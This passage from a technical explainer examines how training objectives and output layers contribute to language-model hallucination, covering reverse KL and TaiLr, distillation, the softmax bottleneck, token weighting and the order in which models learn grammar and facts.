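A simpler limit is that a model's error rate can exceed the data's by at most the total variation distance between their distributions. This holds even when the data contain errors. In the Anna–Ben example, the model that minimises this distance is 0.414 away from the data, and it fabricates the same share of its output.

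### Why a corpus is not enough

The reverse KL may have advantages, but developers don't use it in pretraining because calculating it requires the values of p, and a corpus provides only samples from p.

Samples are enough to minimise the forward KL, because minimising it is the same as minimising log loss, and the model can compute q(x) for every text in the corpus.

The reverse KL is the average of ln q(x) − ln p(x) over texts that the model writes. The model supplies ln q(x), but ln p(x) requires the probability that people would write the same text, which nobody knows. Counting occurrences in the corpus doesn't help, because nearly every new sentence occurs there zero times. Estimating p(x) as zero would make the reverse KL infinite for any model that didn't just recite the corpus.

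A count also cannot separate new truths from new falsehoods. If a woman called Carla lives in Oslo and no training text mentions her, "Carla lives in Oslo" and "Carla lives in Lima" both have a count of zero. A better estimate of p(x) would have to come from elsewhere, such as another model. Zucchet and Linderman conclude that the divergence is fixed in pretraining because only samples are available. Reinforcement learning during pretraining, which scores text the model has written, is one way to bring in outside information.

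Total variation runs into the same obstacle, since its formula also contains p(x).

### TaiLr, an approximation to total variation

Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, tried to work around it. They began by comparing how one training text y changes the model under each measure. The gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change, is approximately

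for the forward KL: −∇q(y) / q(y)

for total variation: −∇q(y) / p(y) if q(y) < p(y), and zero otherwise

When a text is far less probable under the model than in the data, dividing by q(y) gives a much larger step than dividing by p(y). If y has a probability of 0.001 in the data and 0.000001 under the model, the step under total variation is a thousandth of the step under maximum likelihood. Ji and colleagues wanted smaller steps on such texts because many low-probability texts are noise, such as a training summary that doesn't match its article. Total variation also stops raising a text's probability under the model once it reaches the text's probability in the data.

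To avoid needing p(y), they replaced the unknown distribution over the next token with a mixture. A share γ goes entirely to the token that occurs in the text, and the remaining 1 − γ follows the model's own probabilities. This leads to their loss, TaiLr (pronounced "tailor"), in which q is the model's probability for the actual token:

loss = −[q / (γ + (1 − γ)q)] ln q

During training, the bracket acts as a fixed weight on the ordinary log loss. At γ = 0 the weight is 1, so the loss is unchanged. At γ = 0.1, a token the model gives a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.91, while "Leeds", which had a probability of 0.02 in the earlier example, has a weight of 0.17.

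The weight depends only on the model's probability, so a true but surprising birthplace gets the same low weight as a surprising mistake. At γ = 1, the expected update raises the average probability of the actual token, which is the linear score, the improper rule that rewards a forecaster for exaggerating. Smaller values of γ still cause a little exaggeration. In the knuckles example with γ = 0.1, training with the weighted loss settles at a 74% probability for "harmful", although 70% of writers write it. TaiLr can therefore make a model repeat a common myth slightly more often than writers do.

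In their first illustration, total variation put the bell curve on the larger peak and left the gap nearly empty. To test text, they trained a small recurrent network on image captions and treated it as the source of the data, so they knew the true probability of every text. They drew 10,000 captions from it and trained two new networks of the same design, one with log loss and one with TaiLr. Under the source network, the TaiLr network's captions had a perplexity of 26.9, against 31.6 for the log-loss network's, so they were more typical of the true distribution. The two networks predicted held-out captions about equally well (22.4 and 22.6), which suggests that TaiLr hadn't improved its captions by giving up coverage.

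The new networks had the same design as the source, so they could in principle have matched it. But because they were trained on so little data, log loss still led them to put too much probability on texts that the source would hardly ever produce. Ji and colleagues showed this by damaging captions step by step, repeating a word, deleting the last word or substituting a random one. The log-loss network overestimated the probability of the damaged captions, and the overestimate grew with length, while it stayed almost constant with TaiLr.

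TaiLr's gains on real text were smaller but fairly consistent. BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human translations, rose from 34.27 to 35.05 for German-to-English translation. A similar measure of overlap with human news summaries rose from 35.70 to 36.24. For stories written from a title, a measure of resemblance to human text rose from 56.4 to 64.6. TaiLr also beat four other modified losses on most of these measures, including loss truncation, which discards the training examples with the highest loss. The best γ was about 0.1 for translation and about 0.00001 for stories, where many continuations are reasonable.

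None of these scores measures whether a statement is true. "Anna lives in Rome" would overlap almost completely with the reference text "Anna lives in Paris". The damaged captions are also a poor stand-in for fabrications, which are usually well-formed. So TaiLr is good evidence that log loss puts too much probability on unlikely text, but much weaker evidence that it does the same for false statements.

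### Reverse KL in distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The developer can compute p(x) in this case, because the teacher can assign a probability to anything the student writes. This makes the reverse KL usable, though it now compares the student's distribution with the teacher's.

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued in *MiniLLM* that a small student cannot cover everything a large teacher might write. If it tries to, it puts probability on text that the teacher would never produce. They expected the reverse KL to favour correctness over rare variants. In their method, the student writes a response, and the reward for each token is ln p − ln q, which is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability (p) than the student does (q). Training then makes responses with high rewards more likely.

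The plain version of this method favoured short responses, even empty ones, and small students sometimes produced repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly. Gu and colleagues corrected for length and mixed some of the teacher's probabilities into the student's sampling. They also kept an ordinary log loss on pretraining text in the objective.

The students had 120 million to 7 billion parameters and trained on about 12,500 instructions with human-written responses. GPT-4 rated each student's answers alongside reference answers, and the score is the student's total as a percentage of the reference total. On the main test set, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA student trained with reverse KL scored 76.4, compared with 73.7 for one that imitated the teacher's token probabilities in the standard way and 79.0 for the teacher. For a 1.3-billion-parameter student from Meta's OPT family, the difference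 was larger, 60.7 against 52.7. Human raters also preferred the reverse-KL students.

Their method differed from the standard one in two ways, however, since the student also learned from its own text instead of from text written by people or the teacher. Some of the gain may come from that change. Zucchet and Linderman separated the two and found that the divergence, not the source of the text, accounts for the student's lower entropy. All the answers in the comparison were also drawn at random from the student's unaltered probabilities. Many deployed systems sharpen the probabilities before drawing, which may achieve part of the same effect without new training. (It would not help with Anna and Ben, where all four pairs are equally probable.)

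By 2026, reverse KL was common in distillation. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) attributes this to better measured performance, and adds that forward and reverse KL would be equivalent only if the student had sufficient capacity and were perfectly optimised. The 2026 survey of on-policy distillation (in which the student learns from its own text) cites matched comparisons on mathematics in which reverse KL beat forward KL by 2.45 points on average. In one setting, though, the reverse-KL students also had low entropy and wrote much longer responses.

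Gu and colleagues reported a negligible loss of variety, but Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, found a large one. They gave competition mathematics problems to an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained with reverse KL, both from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The teacher was substantially uncertain about the next token (an entropy of at least 1 nat) at 18.5% of positions, and the student at 6.8%.

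Some of the lost variety was useful. Jin and colleagues kept the reverse KL everywhere and added the forward KL at positions where the teacher was uncertain. For students of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, average accuracy over eight attempts rose by 1.16, 0.99 and 1.80 points, and the chance that at least one of the eight was right rose by 1.37, 2.39 and 5.05 points. The second measure improved more, as we would expect if the students had recovered alternative routes to a solution.

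Neither of these studies directly tests whether the reverse KL reduces fabrication. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference and could lower the score for a false statement, but the score also reflects style and completeness. Accuracy on mathematics measures reasoning and provides little evidence about whether a model fabricates birthdays or birthplaces. A direct test would be to ask students trained with forward or reverse KL the same factual questions and count false answers and abstentions separately.

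The teacher's own guesses complicate any such test. If the teacher spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for Edith Marlow, it gives none of them an especially low probability, so the reverse KL doesn't specifically penalize the student for producing the false ones. A student too small to reproduce the spread might put all its probability on a single date, almost certainly a wrong one. It would then give that date in every sample, so running the model twice and discarding answers that disagree would no longer catch the guess.

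## Does the output layer leak probability onto wrong tokens?

The model that confused Anna with Ben fabricated because its design couldn't represent the data. Standard language models have a similar restriction in their output layer, the last step, which turns a summary of the text so far into probabilities for the next token. Some researchers attribute some hallucinations to this restriction.

### From a vector to probabilities

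The network condenses the text so far into a context vector, which is a list of d numbers. Every token in the vocabulary also has a vector of d numbers. To score a token, the program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The softmax then gives

P(token) = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

The output layer gives every token a probability above zero, even a Korean syllable in an English obituary, because e to any power is positive. How much probability the wrong tokens get depends on the gaps between scores. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, if one token scores 20 points more than each of the others, the others share 0.02% of the probability. If it leads by only 15 points, they share 3%.

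Aboulalaâ puts d, the width of the vectors, at roughly one thousand to ten thousand, which is usually far below the number of tokens. A tiny example shows the cost. Let d be 1 and the vocabulary be three towns, with Leeds at −1, York at 0 and Hull at 1. If the context vector is the single number h, the scores are −h, 0 and h, so in every context

P(York)² = P(Leeds) × P(Hull)

Suppose that after some phrase half of writers write Leeds, half write Hull and nobody writes York. The model cannot match this split. Its log loss is lowest at h = 0, where it gives each town, including York, a probability of one third.

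In general, with V tokens and width d, the probabilities must satisfy at least V − 1 − d independent equations of this sort. For 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,000, that is at least 95,999 equations.

### The softmax bottleneck

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) named this restriction in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. They describe a table with a row for every context and a column for every token, where each cell holds the logarithm of the token's true probability in that context. The table's rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none can be built by scaling and adding the other chosen rows. A model's table has a rank of at most d + 1. If the true table has a higher rank, the model must be wrong in at least one context, however good the rest of the network is.

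Nobody knows the true probabilities, so they could only conjecture that the rank of natural language is high. They reasoned that the next word depends closely on context. "Korea" often follows "north" in an article on international politics, but rarely in a textbook on American domestic history.

Their remedy, the mixture of softmaxes, computes several context vectors from the same text, applies the softmax to each, and averages the resulting probabilities. In the three-town example, h = −10 puts almost all the probability on Leeds, and h = 10 puts almost all of it on Hull. Averaging the two distributions gives Leeds and Hull about half each and leaves York with less than 0.01%.

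On a news corpus with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the table of an ordinary model of width 400 had rank 400, and the mixture's had rank 9,981. The mixture lowered perplexity from about 59 to 56 on this corpus, and from 42.77 to 37.10 on a much larger one, where it used slightly fewer parameters. It did not improve models that predict single characters, because their vocabulary is too small for the rank limit to matter.

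These were recurrent networks, an older design. Parthiban, Mao and Inkpen (2021), in *On the Softmax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models*, ran a large set of experiments that challenged the supposed link between higher rank and better prediction. The theorem itself rules out only an exact match and doesn't limit how close a model can come. Raising a probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion changes the table of logarithms as much as raising it from 0.05% to 50%, but only the second error would show up in the text.

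### Tokens that can never rank first

In the example, York's probability also can never exceed both of the others, so a program that always picks the most probable token will never write it. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved in *Stolen Probability* that this happens to any token whose vector lies in the interior of the shape spanned by the other tokens' vectors. If the true answer were such a token, the model would always rank another token above it.

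They looked for these tokens in small recurrent models with widths of 50, 100 and 200. They recorded the highest probability that each of 500 words placed inside the shape by their approximate test reached anywhere in the training text. At width 50, these highest probabilities averaged 0.004%, compared with 44.3% for 500 words not placed inside. At width 200, the average was still only 0.113%, compared with 99.0% for words not placed inside.

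Unreachable tokens, which can never be a model's top choice, were rare in the models people used. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, devised an exact test and applied it to 7 language models, including GPT-2, and 143 translation models. None of the language models had an unreachable token. Thirteen of the translation models did, all from one family with a width of 512. Nearly all of these tokens were junk, such as odd strings of accented letters, though two were recognisable word stems. For a layer of 10,000 tokens with random vectors, they expected no unreachable tokens beyond a width of about 30. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied their code to two more models and also found none.

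The usual output layer adds no separate constant to each token's score. If some context vector gives a token the highest score, a longer vector in the same direction therefore brings that token's probability as close to 1 as we like. So when a factual question has only one right next token, the output layer doesn't stop the model from being almost certain of it. The rest of the network still has to learn to produce the right context vector, which Grivas and colleagues suspect is hard for some tokens.

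### Two right answers with wrong ones between them

The case of Leeds and Hull is harder because it has two right answers. *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* (Chang and McCallum, 2022) gives the example of a jester who wonders whether to bow first to the woman or the king, and then decides on one of them. The next word should be "woman" or "king". In the paper's illustration, GPT-2 gives "king" a probability of 70%, "queen" 15% and "woman" 5%.

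The cause they propose lies in how models arrange word vectors. The difference between "queen" and "king" is about the same as the difference between "woman" and "man", so the vectors for "woman" and "king" add up to the same total as those for "queen" and "man". If this held exactly, then in every context

P(woman) × P(king) = P(queen) × P(man)

and a model trained on writers who split evenly between "woman" and "king" would do best by giving all four words 25%. Half its probability would be on wrong words, the same share as with Anna and Ben.

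Extra width doesn't help as long as the equation holds. In real models it holds only approximately, so a model could separate the words, but Chang and McCallum argue that it may not learn to. They prove a similar restriction for any group of words whose vectors depend on one another in this way.

### How small leaks add up

A small leak at each token adds up over a long text. Suppose 0.1% of the probability at every step is on tokens that make no sense there, and the program samples from the unaltered probabilities. The chance of drawing 500 tokens without a bad one is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so about 39% of such texts would contain at least one. At 3%, the figure Aboulalaâ uses as an illustration, a text of that length would almost certainly contain a bad token, and the average would be 15.

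Developers deal with this by removing unlikely tokens before sampling. The usual method is nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, such as 95%, and rescales those probabilities. Aboulalaâ describes it as the default in deployed chatbots.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason why discarding low-probability tokens works. If the model never underestimates the logarithm of a token's true probability by more than δ, every token that people write keeps at least a fraction e^(−δ) of its true probability, which leaves at most 1 − e^(−δ) in total for tokens they never write. For δ = 0.05 that is 4.9%, so discarding every token below 4.9% would remove all the impossible ones, along with many rare but legitimate ones. Nobody knows the value of δ for a real model.

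No such threshold can remove York, because it is as probable as Leeds and Hull. Finlayson and colleagues therefore designed a method that uses the token vectors. When log loss is at its minimum, the average token vector is the same under the model as under the data, and in the towns example that average is 0. The method checks whether some distribution with the same average gives a token zero probability without raising any other token above a set multiple of the model's probability (say, 1.9 times). Half Leeds and half Hull is such a distribution, so the method rejects York. Removing Leeds would force all the probability onto York, which breaks the limit, so the method keeps Leeds. It keeps Hull for the same reason.

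They tested this by having four sizes of GPT-2 continue 5,000 passages of web text. When both methods cut off many tokens, theirs scored 1.8 to 2.8 points higher on resemblance to human writing than a method that used a threshold alone. In one comparison at that setting, human raters preferred it 48% of the time and the threshold method 47%. With milder cut-offs, neither method was consistently better. They suggest that developers have seen little need for higher-rank output layers because cutting off unlikely tokens already hides most of the damage.

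### Garbled text or false statements?

Leakage into the tail would cause different errors from leakage between two right answers. Tail probability is spread over tens of thousands of tokens, most of them absurd in context. Sampling one gives an obviously broken sentence, such as "She was born in ofthe". A fluent falsehood requires a plausible wrong token, such as the name of another city.

A token from the tail could still lead to a falsehood indirectly. If a text should say that someone was "a teacher" but the program draws "an" instead of "a", fluent continuations include "architect" and "engineer", which are both false. Cutting off unlikely tokens would prevent most accidents of this kind.

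Nucleus sampling doesn't remove the guesses described earlier. At 95%, it keeps 347 of the 365 possible dates for Edith Marlow's birthday, and at least 346 of those are wrong. An output layer with no rank limit wouldn't remove them either, because the model still wouldn't have learned the date.

The leak between right answers is a more serious candidate for a source of fluent falsehood, because "queen" and "York" are both plausible. But it arises only where several different continuations are right, and a question about a birthplace usually has one answer. It should therefore matter most when a model must choose among names or objects already mentioned in a text.

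### Evidence on factual errors

The most direct evidence comes from *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which gave models one context vector for words that had already appeared in the text and another for all other words. In the towns example, if Leeds and Hull had appeared and York had not, York's probability would no longer have to fall between theirs.

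One test sentence listed plates, keys, scissors, toys and balloons, and ended just as the speaker picked one up. GPT-2 with an ordinary softmax gave "phone" a 2% probability, placing it among the five most probable next words. The full method, which added further vectors, removed "phone" from the top five. On Wikipedia text, the names in the modified GPT-2's output overlapped 21% more with those in the preceding passage and 9% more with those in the real continuation.

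They also fine-tuned four models to summarise news and scored the summaries with factCC, an automatic check of whether a summary agrees with its article. The table gives the scores, out of 100, on two collections of news articles.

| Model | First collection, ordinary | First collection, modified | Second collection, ordinary | Second collection, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 46.2 | 48.1 | 25.4 | 27.3 |
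| T5-Base | 47.8 | 48.7 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| BART-Base | 47.9 | 48.3 | 24.1 | 24.2 |
| BART-Large | 49.5 | 50.0 | 26.3 | 24.8 |

The smallest model gained about two points, and BART-Large got worse on the second collection. The gains are hard to attribute to the bottleneck alone, because the modified models also copied more from the article, and copied text is more likely to agree with its source. Chang and colleagues reply that a version with no special copying mechanism did about as well, but that version still treats words from the article separately. They did not run a human evaluation.

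They also informally tried their test sentences on a larger model, GPT-3.5, whose context vector they estimated at about 12,000 numbers. In the sentence about the jester, it gave "woman" a probability of about 67% and "queen" only a small one. Reordering a list of objects could change which object was most probable. They conclude that a larger model eases the bottleneck without removing it. I find this weak evidence that the bottleneck causes falsehoods, because an uneven split between two right answers is not a false statement, and the unevenness could come from elsewhere in the network.

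*MultiHashFormer* (2026) still states the rank limit as a property of the standard output layer, so the mathematics applies to current models. But none of these experiments tests a model from 2025 or 2026 or measures whether a higher-rank output layer reduces false answers from memory, such as invented birthdays or dissertation titles. The evidence links the bottleneck only to some errors that small models make about text they are given.

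## How much of the loss depends on getting facts right?

The log loss is an average over a text's N tokens, so each token has a weight of 1/N, whether it is a comma or somebody's birthplace. Some researchers blame this equal weighting for factual errors, because most tokens carry no facts and training may neglect the few that do.

### One biographical sentence

Suppose a model is given the name "Edith Marlow" and has to predict the rest of the sentence "Edith Marlow was born in Leeds in 1931 and worked as a chemist." If each word is one token and the full stop is another, the model has 12 tokens left to predict.

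| Token | Probability the model gave it | Loss (nats) | Carries a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| was | 0.40 | 0.92 | |
| born | 0.30 | 1.20 | |
| in | 0.80 | 0.22 | |
| Leeds | 0.02 | 3.91 | yes |
| in | 0.40 | 0.92 | |
| 1931 | 0.01 | 4.61 | yes |
| and | 0.25 | 1.39 | |
| worked | 0.10 | 2.30 | |
| as | 0.60 | 0.51 | |
| a | 0.85 | 0.16 | |
| chemist | 0.01 | 4.61 | yes |
| . | 0.30 | 1.20 | |

The three facts make up 25% of the tokens but 60% of the loss (13.1 of 21.9 nats), because an unknown town or year adds a lot of loss and a predictable word such as "a" adds almost none.

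The share of tokens that state facts also depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary. If "chemist" were two tokens, the facts would be 4 tokens out of 13, but their total loss would be the same, because the probabilities of the two pieces multiply to give the probability of the word.

Once the model has learned these facts, their share of the loss falls sharply. If it gave each a probability of 0.9, they would together contribute 0.32 nats, or 3% of the new total. Most of the remaining loss would come from predicting the writer's phrasing, since she could just as well have written "became a chemist". So a small share doesn't by itself show that training gives too little weight to facts, because the model may already have learned them.

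A token's share of the loss also differs from its share of the training signal. With a softmax, slightly raising the actual token's score lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − q, where q is the token's probability. That rate is 0.98 for "Leeds", 0.90 for "worked" and 0.15 for "a". By this measure, the three facts account for 37% of the training signal, which is less than their share of the loss but more than their share of the tokens.

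### Loss by type of word

Measurements on real text show a similar pattern, though only for broad classes of words. *Larger-Context Language Modelling* (2015) used a program to label every word with its part of speech, then averaged the perplexity for each label. Giving a recurrent model more of the preceding text made nouns, verbs and adjectives easier to predict, but made function words, such as "the" and "and", slightly harder. *Building Language Models for Text with Named Entities* (2018) explains that names are hard to predict because there are a great many of them and each is rare.

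A token's rarity only partly explains its loss. In a test on code, *Perplexed* (2024) found a rank correlation of −0.32 between how often a token occurred and its loss, so common tokens tended to be easier to predict. But the best-predicted token occurred only once, and the paper warns that the correlation may not be causal.

*Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens* (Zhang et al., 2025) reports that content words directly following function words dominate the pretraining loss. All three facts about Edith Marlow are in that position, after "in" or "a". *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) instead measured a model's predictions partway through its layers. At the tenth layer, the leading candidate was almost twice as likely to be the final choice for function words and punctuation as for content words.

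Content words include much more than facts, however. "Worked" is a content word, and its loss is 2.30 nats mainly because the writer could have phrased the sentence differently. We therefore can't use these figures to determine what share of a real model's loss depends on facts. Models with similar average loss can also differ in factual knowledge. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and OPT-66B had similar perplexity but differed significantly on a test of whether a model gives higher probability to true completions than to false ones.

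### Training on selected tokens

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) challenged the equal weighting of tokens. They first further trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. After every billion tokens, they measured its loss on each of about 320,000 held-out tokens, then fitted a straight line to each token's losses. The loss fell by more than 0.2 nats on only 26% of the tokens. It stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%.

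They concluded that training wastes effort on tokens that the model has already learned or never will. Their alternative has three steps:

1. Train a reference model on a small, high-quality collection of text.
2. For each token in the large corpus, subtract the reference model's loss from the current model's loss. The difference is the excess loss.
3. Train only on the 60% or 70% of tokens with the highest excess loss. The model still reads the other tokens as context.

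In the sentence about Edith Marlow, the reference model would probably predict "worked" about as well as the current model does. If it gave the word a probability of 0.11, the excess loss would be 0.1 nats, and training would probably skip the word. Training would also skip "Leeds" if the reference model had never been trained on text about her, because it would predict the word only as well as the current model does and the excess loss would be zero. If her biography were in the high-quality collection and the reference model gave "Leeds" a probability of 0.9, the excess loss would be 3.8 nats, and training would keep the word.

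The method favours facts that the reference model predicts well, and can't distinguish an obscure fact from an arbitrary choice of words. Lin, Gou and colleagues found that the tokens whose loss kept fluctuating included gibberish and custom symbols, but also timetables and bibliographic references. They regarded most of this material as noise, although book references are the sort of detail that chatbots fabricate.

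Compared with ordinary training on the same corpus, selection raised average accuracy over nine mathematics tests from 21.6% to 38.1% for TinyLlama and from 55.8% to 66.2% for Mistral-7B. On general text, selection improved the average over 15 tests by 6.8%, with the biggest gains in code and mathematics.

Much of this gain may come from the reference model's data, which included 500 million tokens of curated and synthetic mathematics. When the reference model learned from the same web pages as the main model, selection raised the average score on six tests only from 21.5% to 24.8%. Lin, Gou and colleagues also report that the loss on unselected tokens rose significantly in their mathematical training. They tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters, and suggest that very large models may learn to concentrate on useful text without help. They scored answers to set problems, so their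 results don't show whether selection reduces false statements in free writing.

A later paper, *ssToken* (2025), applies token selection to fine-tuning and looks for a more practical method than one that depends on a reference model. In *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to discarding the easy tokens, which are the majority, because they also contain information about language. They have the model write out its reasoning before it predicts a selected token, reward it for an exact match, and keep the ordinary loss for the remaining tokens. They report improvements of up to 18.76% in mathematics after later training.

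*Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) separates words by type. Function words keep the ordinary loss, and content words get a blend,

(1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × concept loss

where the second part trains the model to predict a concept instead of one exact word. This could reduce the cost of arbitrary phrasing, but it treats "worked" and "Leeds" alike, since both are content words.

### Training on the second half of a sentence

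Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, measured the effect on factual errors directly. In one of their examples, the false sentence "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister", the error comes after "is". They reasoned that factual accuracy depends more on predicting the later part of a sentence correctly, so they set the loss to zero for every token before a chosen point.

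One study further trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on Wikipedia, putting the article's title before each sentence because "He previously served as a U.S. senator" teaches little if the model can't tell who "he" is. The trained models then continued short factual prompts. An automatic check counted the names in each continuation that were missing from the relevant Wikipedia article, and a second check counted the continuations that could be inferred from Wikipedia sentences.

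| Further training | Names not in the article | Continuations supported | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| Wikipedia, ordinary loss | 52.5% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Wikipedia with titles, ordinary loss | 34.4% | 4.2% | 0.3% |
| Wikipedia with titles, loss on second half only | 31.6% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The titles account for 18.0 points of the fall in unsupported names, and the change to the loss for only 2.8. The change to the loss improved the other measure more, which rose from 4.2% to 7.6%. The change also increased repetition, which may explain part of the gain, since a model that repeats itself makes fewer new claims. Lee and colleagues tested it only with the titles, so its separate effect is unknown. The automatic measures seem reasonable. On 200 continuations, they correlated at 0.81 and −0.77 with an expert's judgements, though the expert had co-written the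 paper.

A word's position in a sentence is a rough guide to whether it states a fact. The midpoint of the sentence about Edith Marlow falls just after "Leeds", so this method would train the model on her year of birth and occupation but not on her birthplace. More complex ways to choose the starting point, such as finding the main verb, did no better overall than using the midpoint.

### Do the other tokens drown out the facts?

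*Meta-Learning Online Adaptation of Language Models* (Hu, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) makes the most explicit case that training neglects facts. It suggests that the gradient from noisy tokens drowns out the gradient from factual ones. Its example is a slightly outdated model given the text "The UK Prime Minister is Rishi Sunak. Reports suggest". "Rishi" has a fairly low loss and produces a small gradient because Sunak was already a well-known politician. "Reports" has a high loss because almost anything can begin a sentence, but learning to predict it there would be of little use.

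Over a long training run, however, such words shouldn't stop a model from learning who is prime minister. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so "Rishi" contributes the same term however many other tokens the text contains, and dividing by N rescales all the terms equally. Each occurrence of "Reports" raises the probability the model gives it, and each occurrence of another word in its place lowers that probability. Once the model predicts "Reports" at the right frequency, these changes average out to zero. A model with enough parameters and training would therefore reach the true frequencies for both names and sentence openings, even though the loss weights every token equally.

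Equal weighting can matter when parameters are scarce. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) imagine a corpus in which "Brand A shoes are red" appears 1,000 times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". A model that ignored the brand would do best by giving "red" a probability of 99.9%. Its loss would be 6.9 nats whenever Brand B came up, but its average loss on the colour would be only 0.008 nats. Learning the distinction could reduce the average loss by no more than that, so a small model would lower its loss more by using its parameters elsewhere. The two facts have the same share of the tokens in their sentences, so the neglect comes from how rarely the text mentions Brand B.

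How tokens are weighted can also matter when training time is scarce. Hu and colleagues updated models on a stream of articles, one step at a time, then tested them with questions about the content. Ordinary fine-tuning barely improved the answers, so they trained a small model to assign a weight to each token, rewarding it when a weighted update helped another model answer questions about the document. The learned weights substantially improved retention on three collections of articles, and they also worked on GPT-J, which is far larger than the model used to learn them. Simpler schemes, such as training only on names and dates, helped less. This is good evidence that equal weighting slows learning when each fact appears only once, but pretraining may present a well-known fact thousands of times.

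The evidence on capacity is less direct. Lee and colleagues compared models of 126 million to 530 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same corpus. The share of unsupported names fell from 63.7% in the smallest model to 33.3% in the largest, with no change in how the loss weighted tokens. Larger models may also learn more from each example, so the comparison doesn't separate capacity from speed of learning.

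Liu and colleagues trained base models further on factual statements with the ordinary loss, which weights every token equally. Accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects, rose from 13.1% to 30.0% for Qwen3-4B and from 16.3% to 38.5% for Qwen3-8B, so equal weighting evidently didn't prevent those models from learning more facts. But Llama3-8B fell from 23.7% to 13.4% on PopQA while nearly doubling its score on another test, so the extra training doesn't reliably help. Adding preference pairs, which set a true answer against a false one, raised all three models' accuracy.

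I think the claim that the loss neglects facts is right for rare facts and short training runs, but wrong in general. In the biographical sentence, most of the loss comes from the facts the model doesn't know.

### More weight can mean more guessing

Giving factual tokens more weight also makes the model guess more often instead of abstaining. If each possible token x has a weight w(x) and a true frequency p(x), the weighted log loss is lowest when the model's probability for x is proportional to w(x)p(x). Suppose that 5% of writers answer a question with "I don't know" and 95% give a name, and treat each answer as one token. Under the ordinary loss, the best probability of abstaining is 5%. If names have three times the weight, it falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 3 × 0.95), or 1.7%.

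This distortion disappears if a position in the text gets the same extra weight whichever token occurs there. Then "I don't know" gets the same weight as a name in that position, and the probabilities that minimize the loss are the true frequencies again. Rho-1 doesn't meet this condition, because whether it trains on a position depends on the token there.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) remove factual values from the loss in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. Their model learns to look the values up in a database, so training no longer rewards it for guessing, for example, that Edith Marlow was born in Leeds.

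## Do models become fluent before they learn facts?

A model must learn that a place name follows "was born in" before it can guess a birthplace. It can learn this pattern from any biography, but it can learn where Edith Marlow was born only from texts about her. If models learn the pattern long before the fact, for part of their training they can write well-formed sentences about her but lack the information to make them true.

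### Why the pattern comes first

Suppose a corpus contains one biography for each of 64,000 people, each born in one of 800 equally common cities, and each city's name is a single token in a vocabulary of 32,000. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary has a loss of ln 32,000, or 10.4 nats, on the city's name. Once it has learned that one of the 800 cities comes next, the loss falls to ln 800, or 6.7 nats.

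Learning that pattern lowers the loss by 3.7 nats in every biography. Learning where one person was born removes the remaining 6.7 nats, but only in one biography out of 64,000, so it lowers the average loss by about 0.0001 nats. Every batch of training text also contains many examples of the pattern, which all push the parameters in the same direction, while any one person appears in very few batches.

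After the model becomes fluent but before it learns the facts, it completes "Edith Marlow was born in" with a random city. The resulting sentence is grammatical but false 799 times in 800.

### How many words do grammar and facts need?

In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) compared the original RoBERTa, a 2019 language model trained on about 30 billion words, with versions trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. RoBERTa fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, so it isn't a next-token model, but it is also trained on log loss.

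Training on about 10 million words produced 90% of the possible improvement on tests of syntax. Another test checks whether a model gives a higher probability to a grammatical sentence, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla", than to the same sentence with "disgusts". On this test, models trained on 100 million words came within 9 points of human accuracy, and further data added only 6 points.

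For the published version, Zhang and colleagues added LAMA, a collection of more than 50,000 fill-in-the-blank statements about facts and common sense. Most LAMA scores rose fastest after 100 million words of training text, and many showed no clear sign of levelling off at 30 billion, so the models needed far more text to learn facts than to learn most grammar.

But the order isn't strict. The models learned subject-verb agreement, which occurs in nearly every sentence, almost entirely between 1 million and 10 million words. Rarer constructions that link distant words, as in "Which bikes is John fixing?", took up to 100 million. Even the original RoBERTa never properly learned the rule that makes "Nobody ate at least two cookies" sound odd. How often something appears seems to matter more than whether it is grammar or fact, as we would expect from the arithmetic above.

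### One model at successive checkpoints

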